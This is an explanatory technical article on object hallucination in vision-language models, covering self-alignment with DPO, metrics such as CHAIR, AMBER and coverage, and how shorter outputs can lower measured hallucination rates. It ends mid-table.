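# Hallucination reduction through shorter and less detailed image descriptions

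## Image description models and training on their own feedback

A vision-language model is a language model that takes images and text as input and answers in text. Such models caption photographs, answer questions about them and describe them for people who cannot see them. Their descriptions often contain false statements. One much-studied kind is object hallucination, which means naming an object that is not in the image. Since 2023 developers have tried to reduce it by training models on pairs of descriptions, one better than the other. More recently, some have used the model itself, or another of similar strength, to judge which description is better. Hallucination falls, often by a large factor, but the trained models also tend to name fewer objects overall, including ones that are in the image, which makes the improvement harder to interpret.

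A caption that makes fewer claims has fewer chances to be wrong, so an error-free caption doesn't show that a system is better at recognising what is in a photograph. *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning* (Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues, 2018) prints a photograph of a woman on the phone, with captions from two systems of the time. Neural Baby Talk produced "A woman talking on a cell phone while sitting on a bench", but there is no bench. TopDown produced "A woman is talking on a cell phone", which is correct but makes no claim about a seat. Over the whole test set, however, Neural Baby Talk did better, with an invented object in 7.4 percent of its captions, against 8.4 percent of TopDown's.

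### How a model writes a description and stops

A vision-language model writes one token at a time, where a token is a word or piece of a word. At each step, it uses the image, the instruction and the text so far to compute a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary, then converts these scores into probabilities. Under greedy decoding, it picks the most probable token. Under sampling, it draws a token at random according to the probabilities, so the same photograph can yield different descriptions on different runs.

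The model's vocabulary includes an end-of-sequence token (EOS), which represents no word and ends the description when the model picks it. At each step the model can therefore either continue or stop, although in a well-trained model EOS becomes likely mainly after a full stop.

Yue, Zhang and Jin (2024), in *Less is More*, examined what changes the probability of EOS. They gave 500 detailed descriptions to LLaVA-1.5-7B, a small open model used in much of the research on this subject, and found that the probability of EOS at the end of each sentence rose as the text went on. They then altered the input while keeping the length of the text fixed. Adding noise to the image made stopping more likely. Placing a second, unrelated picture beside the original made it less likely, as did hiding the first 30 tokens of the description. Yue and colleagues infer that the model compares the text so far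 with what it can extract from the image. Noisy and doubled images are both unnatural inputs, but they changed the probability in opposite directions, which supports this interpretation.

Another way to change where a description stops is to add a constant to the EOS logit at every step, as Lee (2026) does in *Say Less, Hallucinate Less?*. A positive constant can end the description sooner and leaves the rest of the model unchanged. Under greedy decoding, the result is the original description cut off at the first step where the raised EOS logit exceeds every other token's logit.

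Yue and colleagues include a photograph of a surfer among their examples of errors gathering towards the end of long outputs. LLaVA-1.5-7B describes the man, his wetsuit and his board in three sentences. It then adds several cars parked along the shore, "likely belonging to beachgoers or spectators", and a further sentence about where the cars stand. Ending the description after the third sentence would remove the cars without changing the model's ability to tell whether there are cars on a beach.

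Rohrbach and colleagues name two main reasons a model describes objects that aren't in the image. It may misread the image, or it may follow habits of language and write words that usually go together. In one of their examples, a system captioned a plate of food as having broccoli "and a fork". A model working from the image alone predicted bowl, broccoli, carrot and dining table, while a model working from the preceding words alone ranked "fork" first, so the fork came from the wording of the caption.

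How often a model's descriptions include invented objects depends heavily on how much it writes. The systems that Rohrbach and colleagues tested in 2018 invented an object in 7.4 to 17.7 percent of their captions. LLaVA-1.5-7B did so in half of its descriptions when Yue and colleagues ran it on 500 photographs. But the older captions were short, while LLaVA's descriptions averaged about 100 words, so the comparison is weak evidence of which generation of models recognises objects better.

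### Preference pairs and DPO

A preference pair consists of two responses to the same prompt and a verdict on which is better. The older way to use such pairs was to fit a separate reward model that predicts the verdicts, and then to train the language model by reinforcement learning to earn a high reward. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed that one can skip the reward model and train on the pairs directly. Their method, DPO, minimises this loss:

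$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\beta \log \rho(y_w) - \beta \log \rho(y_l)\big)\Big], \qquad \rho(y)=\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, which for a vision-language model is the image and the instruction. The preferred response is $y_w$ and the dispreferred one is $y_l$. $\mathcal{D}$ is the collection of pairs, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over it. $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the model in training, with weights $\theta$, assigns to the whole response $y$. It is the product of the probabilities of all the response's tokens, including the final EOS. $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model, a frozen copy from before training, so the ratio $\rho(y)$ is the factor by which training has changed the probability of a response. The logistic function $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$ maps any number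 to one between 0 and 1. The constant $\beta$ sets how strongly training keeps the model close to the reference.

Before training, the two models are identical, so both ratios equal 1 and the loss on any pair is $\log 2$, or about 0.69. If training then doubles the probability of the preferred description and halves that of the other, the expression inside $\sigma$ with $\beta = 0.1$ becomes $0.1 \times 2\log 2$, about 0.14, and the loss drops to about 0.63.

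The formula follows from a standard model of choice. Assume that every response has a hidden quality $r(x,y)$ and that a judge prefers $y_w$ to $y_l$ with probability $\sigma(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l))$. The aim is a model whose responses have high quality, minus a penalty, weighted by $\beta$, for drifting from the reference. The best such model has a known form:

$$\pi(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

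where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to one. Solving for the quality gives $r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$. $Z(x)$ is very expensive to compute, but it depends only on the prompt. Both responses in a pair share the prompt, so it cancels when one subtracts one quality from the other, and the DPO loss is what remains.

Each update raises the probability of the preferred response and lowers that of the dispreferred one, giving more weight to pairs that the model still ranks in the wrong order. When Rafailov and colleagues left out this weighting, the model could degenerate.

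No term in the loss compares a description with the photograph. Training favours accuracy if the preferred descriptions in $\mathcal{D}$ are more accurate, but it can also favour naming fewer objects if those descriptions happen to name fewer.

### One round of self-alignment

In self-alignment, the model, or one of similar strength, both writes the responses and judges them. A round begins with images, each paired with an instruction such as a request for a detailed description. The model writes several candidate descriptions of every image, and a judge scores them. The developer keeps the highest-scoring candidate as $y_w$ and the lowest-scoring one as $y_l$, then trains the model on these pairs with DPO. The trained model writes the candidates for the next round.

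Zhou, Fan and colleagues (2024), in *Calibrated Self-Rewarding Vision Language Models*, follow this recipe closely. They ran their method, CSR, for three rounds on the same set of about 13,000 prompts with their images, using the model from the end of each round as the reference in the next. Fine-tuning the 7B version of LLaVA-1.5 took roughly three and a half hours on a single graphics processor. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *RLAIF-V*, vary the pairing by accepting any two candidates with different scores and keeping at most two pairs per instruction. They run four rounds with 4,000 instructions in each, and collect new pairs every round because training changes the model's output and the old pairs stop resembling it.

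The obvious attraction of training a model on its own feedback is lower cost. Human annotators are slow and expensive, and cannot cover the range of mistakes that a model makes. Proprietary models such as GPT-4V can replace them, but each judgement costs money, and a developer who relies on these models learns little about how to improve a model when no stronger one is available.

Letting the model write both answers in a preference pair may also help. Yu and colleagues compared pairs made entirely of LLaVA-1.5-7B's own samples with pairs in which the preferred answer was human-annotated. The model invented objects in 10.1 percent of its descriptions after training on its own samples, compared with 25.7 percent after training on the pairs with human answers. They suspect that the human answers introduced superficial differences in style, and that the model learned those instead of the difference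 in accuracy. Zhou and colleagues similarly argue that preferred and rejected answers from outside the model are too easy for it to tell apart.

The weakness of this approach is that a judge no better than the model can make the same mistakes. If the model describes a fork that isn't in the image because "fork" and "broccoli" often occur together in text, the judge may accept it for the same reason, and training on that pair then reinforces the error.

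How much this matters depends on what the judge has to do. When Yu and colleagues asked an open-source judge for one overall score per response, human evaluators agreed with only 66.7 percent of the resulting pairs. Training on those pairs reduced the share of descriptions containing an invented object only from 54.5 to 53.1 percent. When they split each response into single claims and had the judge answer yes or no to each, agreement rose to 96.7 percent and the share of faulty descriptions fell to 20.6 percent. Checking one claim is evidently easier than writing an accurate description or grading a whole one, which is the best reason to think a model can learn from its own judgments.

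### Whose feedback it is

Papers on this subject often use the term "AI feedback" without saying how the judge compares with the model being trained, though the difference between the two affects what a result can show.

In the strictest form of this training, all the feedback comes from the model itself. Yu and colleagues trained OmniLMM, an open model with 12 billion parameters, on its own ratings of its descriptions, and the share of descriptions with an invented object fell from 19.4 to 4.5 percent. CSR comes close to this form. LLaVA-1.5 scores its own sentences, but CLIP, a separate model that measures how well a text matches an image, corrects the scores.

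A peer is a different model of comparable ability. It may not make all the same errors as the model being trained, but it is no better overall at recognising objects.

The 7B model that Yu and colleagues released was trained on feedback from LLaVA-NeXT, which has 34 billion parameters, so any gain in recognition could have come from the larger judge. The label "RLAIF-V" covers both this model and OmniLMM, which was trained on its own feedback, so their results are easy to confuse.

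In the most detailed study of the question so far, Lee examined four public models that other groups had derived from LLaVA-1.5-7B by preference training. Only one of them, CSR, learned from its own scores. RLAIF-V learned from a larger judge model, CHAIR-DPO took its reward from a metric that counts wrong objects, and HA-DPO used dispreferred responses into which its developers had inserted hallucinations.

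### Better recognition or fewer claims

After training, the 7B model from Yu and colleagues invented objects in 10.5 percent of its descriptions, compared with 12.6 percent for the 34B model that served as its judge. A model can invent objects less often than its judge if checking claims is easier than making them, or if it makes fewer claims.

Training can lead a model to both recognise more and leave more out in the same description. Zhou and colleagues show a zoo photograph that LLaVA-1.5-13B, before training, described as a mother cuddling two girls on a street, with a crowd, benches, umbrellas, a clock and a handbag. After three rounds of CSR, the model placed the family at a zoo, next to "a large, long-haired animal like a yak or a bison". The untrained model had missed the animal, so the trained model did recognise more. The new description also omits the benches, umbrellas, clock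 and handbag, but the model could have dropped these simply by becoming readier to leave things out, without any better recognition.

Lee points out that a model can lower its hallucination rate, the share of named objects that are not in the image, by mentioning fewer objects, without recognising the image any better. All four models in that study named fewer kinds of object than LLaVA-1.5-7B, although their descriptions stayed long. The pattern also occurs outside preference training. Sandhu, Senapati and Kammachi (2026), in *Targeting the Attention Heads Behind Object Hallucination in LLaVA*, adjusted a small set of the components that LLaVA-1.5-7B uses to draw on the image. The model hallucinated fewer objects, but its captions became shorter, and the share of objects in the image that it named fell from 0.78 to 0.70.

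A caption is a summary, so leaving out detail is not necessarily a fault. Rohrbach and colleagues cite a captioning challenge whose human judges cared more about correctness than specificity. They also cite a study of visually impaired readers, some of whom wanted correct captions above all, while others preferred fuller ones. But developers who report a lower hallucination rate usually mean that the model has become better at describing what is there. Because the rate also falls when the model describes less, they need to count the objects its descriptions leave out to support that claim.

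## Measuring wrong objects and missing objects

Automatic measures of object hallucination compare two lists: the objects a description names and the objects that annotators marked in the photograph. An object here means a kind of object, so two dogs make one entry. Let $M$ be the set of objects named and $G$ the set annotated. Objects in both sets are right, objects only in $M$ are wrong, and objects only in $G$ are missing. Three quantities follow:

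$$H_u=\frac{|M\setminus G|}{|M|},\qquad \text{coverage}=\frac{|M\cap G|}{|G|},\qquad F_1=\frac{2PR}{P+R}=\frac{2\,|M\cap G|}{|M|+|G|}$$

Lee calls $H_u$ the distinct-object hallucination rate because each object counts once, no matter how often the text repeats it. $P$ is precision, or $1-H_u$, and $R$ is coverage. The set-level F1 is the harmonic mean of $P$ and $R$, so it is high only when both are high.

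Take a photograph with 8 annotated objects and three captions for it.

| Caption | Right | Wrong | Missing | Hallucination rate | Coverage | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 2 | 2 | 25% | 75% | 75% |
| B | 3 | 0 | 5 | 0% | 37.5% | 54.5% |
| C | 6 | 0 | 2 | 0% | 75% | 85.7% |

Suppose a model wrote caption A before training. If it writes C afterwards, it has dropped its two errors and kept everything else, whereas if it writes B, it has also dropped half of what it had right. The hallucination rate falls from 25 percent to zero in both cases. Coverage differs between them, and so does F1, but only because F1 includes coverage.

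### CHAIR and repeated mentions

The most widely used measure is CHAIR, short for Caption Hallucination Assessment with Image Relevance, which Rohrbach and colleagues introduced in 2018. It consists of two rates:

$$\text{CHAIR}_i=\frac{\text{wrong object mentions}}{\text{all object mentions}},\qquad \text{CHAIR}_s=\frac{\text{captions with a wrong object}}{\text{all captions}}$$

The caption that puts a woman with a cell phone on a non-existent bench mentions three objects (person, phone and bench), so its CHAIRi is one third. It also counts as one faulty caption in CHAIRs, where the "s" stands for "sentence" because captions in 2018 were usually one sentence long. More recent work, such as *Exploring Causes and Mitigation of Hallucinations in Large Vision Language Models* (2025), applies the same rate to whole captions. A five-sentence description then counts as one faulty caption whether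 it contains one invented object or six.

The photographs come from COCO, a collection of everyday scenes in which annotators outlined every object belonging to one of 80 categories. The scoring program splits a caption into words, makes them singular and looks them up in a list of synonyms, so that "player" becomes "person". A special rule stops "hot dog" from counting as a dog. The list of true objects combines the outlined objects with those that people mentioned when they captioned the same photograph. Rohrbach and colleagues found that they needed both sources, because with only one the program marked correct mentions as hallucinations. Annotators outlined dining tables but not coffee tables, though people call either one a "table", and caption writers leave out much of what is in the scene.

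Neither CHAIR rate registers a missing object. Later papers therefore often report coverage alongside them, under the name object recall.

The formulas are also unclear about whether repeated mentions of an object count. Rohrbach and colleagues wrote CHAIRi with set brackets, which suggests that each object counts once. But *Mitigating Hallucinations in Multimodal LLMs via Object-aware Preference Optimization* (Compagnoni, Caffagni and colleagues, 2025) treats the objects as a list, so an object named three times counts three times. Suppose caption A mentions each of its six correct objects a second time. It now has 12 correct mentions and 2 wrong ones, so its mention-level rate falls from 25 to 14.3 percent. Its distinct-object rate stays at 25 percent and its coverage at 75 percent, because it names no new objects.

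In Lee's tests on COCO, 57 to 65 percent of object mentions repeated a category the same description had already named, though some of these referred to a second person or car, which the scoring also counts as repetition. LLaVA-1.5-7B had a CHAIRi of 14.4 percent but a distinct-object rate of 26.4 percent. Lee's counts imply that it mentioned each right object about 2.7 times and each wrong one about 1.3 times, so repetition lowered its CHAIRi.

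Repetition can make a model look better than its base model when it isn't. Lee forced HA-DPO, one of the preference-trained models, to write until it matched the base model's coverage, and 83 percent of its object mentions were repeats. Its CHAIRi was then 1.7 points better than the base model's, but its distinct-object rate was 1.2 points worse, a difference within the margin of error. Repetition can also make CHAIRi worse. Jeong, Choi and Yu (2026), in *ReWEIGH the Evidence*, tested a method that lowers the scores of words with weak support in the image. When they removed the limit on its strength, fewer captions contained an invented object, but the text became repetitive and CHAIRi rose from 12.7 to 29.7 percent.

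### AMBER and Object HalBench

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *AMBER*, built a second benchmark, partly because many models had already trained on the standard annotated datasets. It has 1,004 photographs, and its annotators listed all visible objects, including background such as carpet and floor. They also listed objects that are absent but that a model is likely to imagine in the scene. The scoring program extracts the nouns from a response and discards those that are on none of AMBER's lists, such as "picture" or "side". Let $M$ be the remaining objects, $G$ the annotated ones and $I$ the list of likely inventions. Each response then receives four scores:

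$$\text{CHAIR}=1-\frac{|M\cap G|}{|M|},\quad \text{Cover}=\frac{|M\cap G|}{|G|},\quad \text{Hal}=\begin{cases}1&\text{if CHAIR}\neq 0\\0&\text{otherwise}\end{cases},\quad \text{Cog}=\frac{|M\cap I|}{|M|}$$

Caption A would have a CHAIR of 25 percent, a Cover of 75 percent and a Hal of 1. If one of its two wrong objects were on the list of likely inventions, its Cog would be 12.5 percent. AMBER's CHAIR corresponds to CHAIRi, Hal to CHAIRs and Cover to object recall. Cog has no counterpart in the older benchmark. Wang and colleagues intended it to measure whether a model's inventions resemble the associations people make.

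CHAIR and Hal can rank models differently. Among the nine models that Wang and colleagues tested, GPT-4V had the lowest CHAIR, at 4.6 percent, compared with 5.5 percent for Qwen-VL. But GPT-4V had a higher Hal than Qwen-VL, with errors in 30.7 percent of its responses compared with 23.6 percent. GPT-4V also covered more of the annotated objects, 67.1 percent compared with 49.4 percent, and a response that names more objects has more chances to include a wrong one.

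AMBER's formula for CHAIR appears to count each object once, but the official program probably counts repeats. LLaVA-1.5-7B has a CHAIR of 7.5 percent in Lee's scores, which match the official program's, compared with 12.0 percent when each noun counts once.

Jeong and colleagues warn against equating CHAIR rates on AMBER and COCO, since the vocabularies differ. Coverage is not directly comparable between the two either. In Lee's tests, LLaVA-1.5-7B named 80.5 percent of the annotated objects on COCO and 51.8 percent on AMBER, whose annotators listed much more of each scene.

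A third benchmark, Object HalBench, uses 300 COCO photographs and eight differently worded requests for a description. It measures the share of responses with at least one invented object (the response-level rate) and the share of object mentions that are wrong (the mention-level rate). A language model, rather than a synonym list, extracts the objects from the text. Compagnoni and colleagues say that this extractor is GPT-3.5 and that it identifies objects more accurately. But Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) name GPT-4 in *KVSmooth*, so a score on this benchmark may depend partly on which extractor a developer used.

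The response-level rate also depends on whether it counts responses that name no COCO object. Jiang and colleagues report it both ways. LLaVA-1.5 named a COCO object in 283 of its 300 responses, and its two rates were 45.3 and 48.1 percent. Those figures fit 136 faulty responses divided by 300 and by 283, though the labels for the two versions seem to be swapped in the paper's table. A model could lower the rate that includes all responses by naming no COCO object in more of them.

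### Averaging over images

A benchmark has hundreds of photographs, and there are two common ways to combine them. If description $k$ names $n_k$ objects, of which $w_k$ are wrong, and there are $K$ descriptions, then

$$\text{pooled rate}=\frac{\sum_k w_k}{\sum_k n_k},\qquad \text{per-image rate}=\frac{1}{K}\sum_k\frac{w_k}{n_k}$$

Papers differ in whether they pool results over all samples or score each description separately. *Plausible May Not Be Faithful* (2022) computes CHAIRi over all samples together and interprets it as the probability that a generated object is a hallucination. *Exploring Causes and Mitigation of Hallucinations in Large Vision Language Models* describes the same metric as a proportion within individual captions. Wang and colleagues define AMBER's scores for each response and then average them, while Lee pools the distinct-object rate across samples.

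Suppose captions A and B describe two different photographs. One names 8 objects, 2 of them wrong, and the other names 3, all correct. The pooled error rate is 2 out of 11, or 18.2 percent, while the per-image rate is the average of 25 and 0 percent, or 12.5 percent. The gap can be even larger for coverage. A model that names both objects in a photograph with two and 3 of the 8 in another has a pooled coverage of 50 percent and a per-image coverage of 68.8 percent.

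The two averages can also respond differently to the same change. If caption A shrinks to 3 right objects and 1 wrong one, its error rate stays at 25 percent, so the per-image rate stays at 12.5 percent. But the pooled rate falls from 18.2 to 14.3 percent, because the less accurate caption now contributes fewer objects to the total. A model could therefore lower its pooled rate by writing less about the photographs it describes least accurately, without becoming more accurate on any of them. A pooled result from one paper is not comparable with a per-image result from another, because converting between them requires the counts for every image.

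A description that names no listed object causes a further problem, because its own rate is zero divided by zero. Lee gives an example from RLAIF-V, another of the preference-trained models, using a photograph that contains a truck. The base model named the truck, but also a car, a fire hydrant and a traffic light that weren't there. RLAIF-V wrote 82 words without naming any COCO category. This description adds nothing to either total in the pooled rate and counts as free of error in CHAIRs, so only coverage reflects the missing truck.

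Published scores for the same model can differ widely even on one benchmark. For LLaVA-1.5-7B, Lee reports an AMBER CHAIR of 7.5 percent and Compagnoni and colleagues report 7.6, but Jeong and colleagues report 3.7. Jeong and colleagues stopped descriptions at 128 tokens, while Lee allowed 512. That might explain part of the gap, but earlier stopping should also noticeably reduce coverage, and the two coverage figures are close, at 50.5 and 51.8 percent. The cause is unclear. A reported improvement is therefore easiest to trust when the same researchers scored the base model with the same program and settings.

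### What single scores hide

Developers often want one number with which to rank models. AMBER offers one:

$$\text{AMBER Score}=\tfrac{1}{2}\,(1-\text{CHAIR}+F_1)$$

The F1 in this formula comes from a separate set of yes/no questions about the photographs, not from the objects in a description. It measures how well a model recognises the questions whose correct answer is "no". The formula omits Cover, and Qwen-VL came second of the nine models on the AMBER Score despite having the lowest Cover. This omission matters most for a method that cuts both errors and content. Compagnoni and colleagues list one, REVERSE, that reduced the share of faulty responses to 10.2 percent while Cover fell from 51.7 to 26.9.

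The set-level F1 includes coverage, but it also fixes how much a wrong object counts relative to a missing one. Suppose a description gains one more object, which has probability $p$ of being in the image. On average the numerator $2|M\cap G|$ rises by $2p$, and the denominator $|M|+|G|$ rises by 1, so the expected F1 goes up whenever $p$ is greater than half the current F1. For caption A, with an F1 of 75 percent, adding any object with more than a 37.5 percent chance of being there raises the expected score. This threshold is the same no matter who reads the caption. Some readers might accept a guess that is more likely wrong than right in exchange for a fuller description, but a blind reader deciding whether to trust a caption probably would not.

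Papers also compute F1 in different ways. Jeong and colleagues take precision as one minus CHAIRi, which counts repeated mentions, and combine it with a recall that counts each category once. Lee's figures give LLaVA-1.5-7B an F1 of 76.9 percent when precision and recall both count each object once, and about 83 percent by the mixed method. Under the mixed method, repeating the correct objects in Caption A would raise its F1 from 75 to 80 percent. The choice of method can also reverse a comparison. RLAIF-V's F1 is 1.8 points above the base model's when each object counts once, though the difference is not significant, and 2.9 points below it by the mixed method.

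Some researchers change the exchange rate deliberately, using a more general score:

$$F_\beta=\frac{(1+\beta^2)PR}{\beta^2P+R}=\frac{(1+\beta^2)\,|M\cap G|}{|M|+\beta^2|G|}$$

With $\beta=1$ this is F1. Jiang and colleagues follow earlier work in using $\beta=0.2$ to reduce the effect of missed objects. $\beta^2$ is then 0.04, so the number of annotated objects adds very little to the denominator. The table below adds a caption D, which names one of the eight objects and nothing else.

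| Caption | Right | Wrong | F1 | F-beta (0.2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 2 | 75.0% | 75.0% |
| B | 3 | 0 | 54.5% | 94.0% |
| C | 6 | 0 | 85.7% | 98.7% |
| D | 1 | 0 | 22.2% | 78.8% |

Naming one object correctly now scores higher than naming six and getting two wrong. A fourth object is worth adding to Caption B only if the chance that it is in the image exceeds 90 percent, whereas under F1 a 27 percent chance would be enough.

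A result from Jiang and colleagues has the same pattern. They scored descriptions with OPOPE, a test that checks which objects a description mentions from a sample of present and absent ones. One of the methods they compared, PAI, makes a model attend more to the image as it writes. With PAI, LLaVA-1.5's F-beta rose from 85.0 to 86.5 percent, which would look like an improvement on its own, but its accuracy fell from 76.8 to 71.0. Solving the formula for recall shows that the share of present objects that the descriptions mentioned must have dropped from about 64 to 48 percent, which explains the lower accuracy.

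### What lists of objects leave out

All the measures so far detect only objects on a fixed list. For example, the description of a surfer that ended with nonexistent cars also mentioned his wetsuit. COCO has categories for people and surfboards but not wetsuits, so mentioning the wetsuit doesn't raise coverage if it is in the image or the hallucination rate if it isn't, and a model that stopped mentioning clothes would not score lower.

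The list for any one photograph is also short. Lee's counts of missed categories imply about 1,555 annotated categories across 500 COCO photographs, or roughly three per photograph. A coverage of 80 percent on COCO therefore means a model usually names the two or three main things in view, which is a modest standard for a 90-word description. AMBER's vocabulary is still a list of nouns, but a broader one. It covers nature and architecture, for example, and includes over a dozen kinds of fruit where earlier datasets had three.

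Object hallucination rates don't cover attributes or relations. If a caption calls a blue car red, or puts a cup beside a laptop when the cup is on top of it, every object in the caption is still right. AMBER's annotators recorded attributes and relations, but the benchmark uses them only in its yes/no questions. Models' answers to these questions suggest that such errors are common. GPT-4V, the best of the nine models overall, had an F1 of 94.5 percent on questions about whether an object exists and 82.2 percent on questions about attributes. On relations, most models answered only around 70 percent of the questions correctly. A model with a lower object hallucination rate may therefore still make any number of mistakes about colour, number and position, or it may have stopped mentioning these details.

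### Scoring small factual units

Newer measures for detailed captions, such as DCScore, replace the list of objects with small factual units. A language model first splits the description into statements that can each be true or false on their own. "A red car is parked beside two bicycles" contains about six: there is a car, it is red, it is parked, there are bicycles, there are two of them, and the car is beside them. A judge model then checks each unit, and compares the description with a reference that people have written or corrected. In outline, the scores are

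$$\text{precision}=\frac{\text{units judged true}}{\text{units in the description}},\qquad \text{recall}=\frac{\text{reference units the description conveys}}{\text{units in the reference}}$$

If the car is blue, CHAIR still counts a car and a bicycle and no errors, while unit-level precision falls to five sixths. A caption that leaves out the colour has perfect precision, but its recall is lower if the reference mentions the colour. These are the same two measures as before, but they cover far more of the description's content.

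These scores share a weakness with CHAIRi, since a model can improve them by adding obvious true statements. A description with 8 true units and 2 false ones has a precision of 80 percent. Adding ten true units as obvious as "the scene is outdoors" raises it to 90 percent, although the two false statements are still there.

The judge's mistakes are a larger problem. They occur even on single statements, which are easier to check than a whole response, and they affect the comparison between models. Suppose the judge rejects 5 percent of true statements and accepts 30 percent of false ones. A model whose true precision is 90 percent then scores 88.5, and one at 80 percent scores 82, so a 10-point gap shrinks to 6.5. That is tolerable if the judge errs equally often on both models, but the ranking can reverse if it tends to accept one model's particular hallucinations. The risk is greatest when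 a developer scores a model with the judge that supplied its training feedback, because training may have taught the model to make the errors that this judge misses.

Scores also depend on what information the judge has. MMHal-Bench, a set of 96 questions about images, grades each answer as a whole on a scale from 0 to 6. In the version that Jeong and colleagues ran, GPT-4.1 mini judged the answers using a list of the image's contents and a reference answer, without the image itself. Such a judge cannot confirm a true detail that the list omits, and may mark it as invented. This can happen more often with more detailed descriptions, so a text-only judge may penalise the thoroughness that unit-level recall is supposed to measure.

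## Why longer descriptions contain more errors

A longer description names more objects, so it has more chances to be wrong, and the added objects may also be less reliable than the earlier ones. Suppose every object a model names has a 5 percent chance of being wrong, regardless of its position in the text. A description with $n$ objects then contains an error with probability $1-0.95^n$, which is 18.5 percent for four objects and 40 percent for ten. CHAIRs would therefore rise with length, while CHAIRi would stay at 5 percent. In the experiments below, CHAIRi usually rises too, so the added objects are more likely to be wrong on average.

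### Words, objects and specificity

"Shorter" can mean fewer words, fewer distinct objects or less specific claims. "A dog lies on a sofa" has six words and two objects. "In this picture we can see a dog, and the dog lies on a sofa" has 15 words and the same two objects. "Dog and ball on a sofa" has three objects in six words. "A husky lies on a sofa" has as many words and objects as the first example but is more specific, and it is wrong if the dog is a malamute.

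Object metrics mostly miss changes in specificity. If a scoring list groups "husky" under "dog", as CHAIR's list groups "player" under "person", a caption gets the same score with either word. A model can therefore become less specific by replacing breeds with "dog", without any change in its word count, hallucination rate or coverage. *Exploring Causes and Mitigation of Hallucinations in Large Vision Language Models* reports recall and word count alongside CHAIR. These checks are a sensible minimum, but they don't measure specificity.

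### Why errors gather late

*Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models by Self-Injecting Hallucinations* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which LLaVA-1.5-7B describes a photograph of a black cat on a green couch. The model first correctly mentions the cat and the couch, then adds a dining table, some books and a chair that are not in the photograph.

One explanation is that a description starts with the large, clear objects, which leaves only those that are small, partly hidden or absent. Yue and colleagues argue that models keep describing anyway because of their training data. The detailed captions that models learn from often combine the observations of several annotators or specialised vision systems, so they mention things the model cannot make out. The model still learns to match their length and level of detail.

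The other explanation is that a model relies on its earlier text when writing later text, as when the wording of a caption about broccoli led to the mention of a fork. In a longer description, the model has more earlier text to rely on. *Understanding Alignment in Multimodal LLMs* (Amirloo, Fauconnier and colleagues, 2024) adds that the language model inside such a system learned from text alone before its developers connected it to images, so it tends to favour a familiar continuation over the picture. For example, a dining table is a familiar continuation once the text mentions a couch.

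Some direct evidence supports this second explanation. In *Self-Consistency as a Free Lunch*, Han, Hao and colleagues (2025) turned the claims in a model's descriptions into yes/no questions, asked the same model those questions, and checked a sample of 100 per model by hand. When LLaVA-1.5-7B answered "no" about whether an object existed, it was right 94 percent of the time. The model had evidently described objects that it could recognise as absent. But the figure doesn't measure how often the model would answer "no" about the objects it invented, so poor visual recognition could still account for many of them.

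Lu and colleagues credit *Analyzing and Mitigating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* (2023) with the observation that errors come late in a description. They tested this by deleting one sentence at a time from LLaVA-1.5-7B's descriptions.

| Sentence removed | None | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Descriptions with a wrong object | 51.0% | 49.8% | 49.6% | 47.0% | 39.4% | 37.0% |

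Deleting a sentence removes every error from a description only if that sentence held every mention of a wrong object. The fifth sentence was therefore the only source of error in 14 percent of descriptions, and the first in about 1 percent. The test is slightly biased towards late positions, because an invented object mentioned early and again later survives the deletion of its first mention. A larger problem is that Lu and colleagues report neither coverage nor the number of objects in each sentence. A fifth sentence that lists six objects will contain more errors than a first sentence that lists two, even at the same accuracy per object. The test shows where the errors are, but not whether later sentences have more of them because they name more objects or because they get a larger share wrong.

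They also report that 98 percent of the objects LLaVA-1.5-7B hallucinated are ones that co-occur with objects it named correctly. This means little by itself, since almost any two household objects will appear together somewhere in a large set of descriptions. A more informative figure is that 67.9 percent of the hallucinated objects were among the five that most often co-occur with a correctly named object. But correctly named objects also tend to be ones that often appear together, and there is no comparable figure for them.

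A training experiment in the same paper is better evidence. Lu and colleagues built preference pairs by replacing some sentences in a model's own description with sentences about absent objects and using the altered version as the dispreferred response. When the absent objects were ones that often appear with those already in the text, training reduced the share of faulty descriptions from 51.0 to 38.1 percent. With random absent objects, it fell only to 44.4 percent. Training presumably works better when the inserted errors resemble the model's real ones, so co-occurrence does seem to be part of the pattern. Position mattered much less. The method normally favours later sentences when choosing which to replace, and removing this preference raised the share only from 38.1 to 39.7 percent. The preference was mild, though, since the last sentence was only twice as likely to be chosen as the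 first.

### Training the decision to stop

One remedy for models that write too much is to train their decision about when to stop, as Yue and colleagues did in early 2024. They first measured which parts of the input LLaVA-1.5-7B drew on. For an ordinary word, the current sentence mattered about as much as all the earlier sentences together, but for the end-of-sequence (EOS) token, the earlier sentences mattered most. This fits their view that the model compares its whole text with the image before it stops.

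Ordinary training interferes with that comparison. The standard loss raises the probability of the next token in the reference caption and lowers all the others. At every position where the caption continues, EOS is among the others, and the loss pushes it down in proportion to the probability the model gave it. If the model was ready to stop because it had run out of things it could see, training penalises it for that. Yue and colleagues removed the penalty by leaving EOS out of the calculation wherever the caption continues:

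$$p_y=\frac{e^{z_y}}{\sum_{j\neq \text{EOS}}e^{z_j}}$$

Here $z_j$ is the logit of token $j$ and $y$ is the correct next token. At the end of the caption, the ordinary loss still applies and raises the probability of EOS. The table shows results on 500 COCO photographs after one pass of training on 23,000 detailed captions.

| Model | Words | CHAIRs | CHAIRi | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 100.6 → 79.7 | 50.0 → 40.2 | 15.4 → 12.3 | 77.1 → 75.7 |
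| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 100.9 → 85.1 | 47.2 → 36.8 | 13.0 → 11.4 | 77.3 → 75.3 |
| LLaVA-7B | 57.8 → 39.9 | 35.4 → 27.0 | 13.8 → 13.2 | 64.8 → 57.1 |
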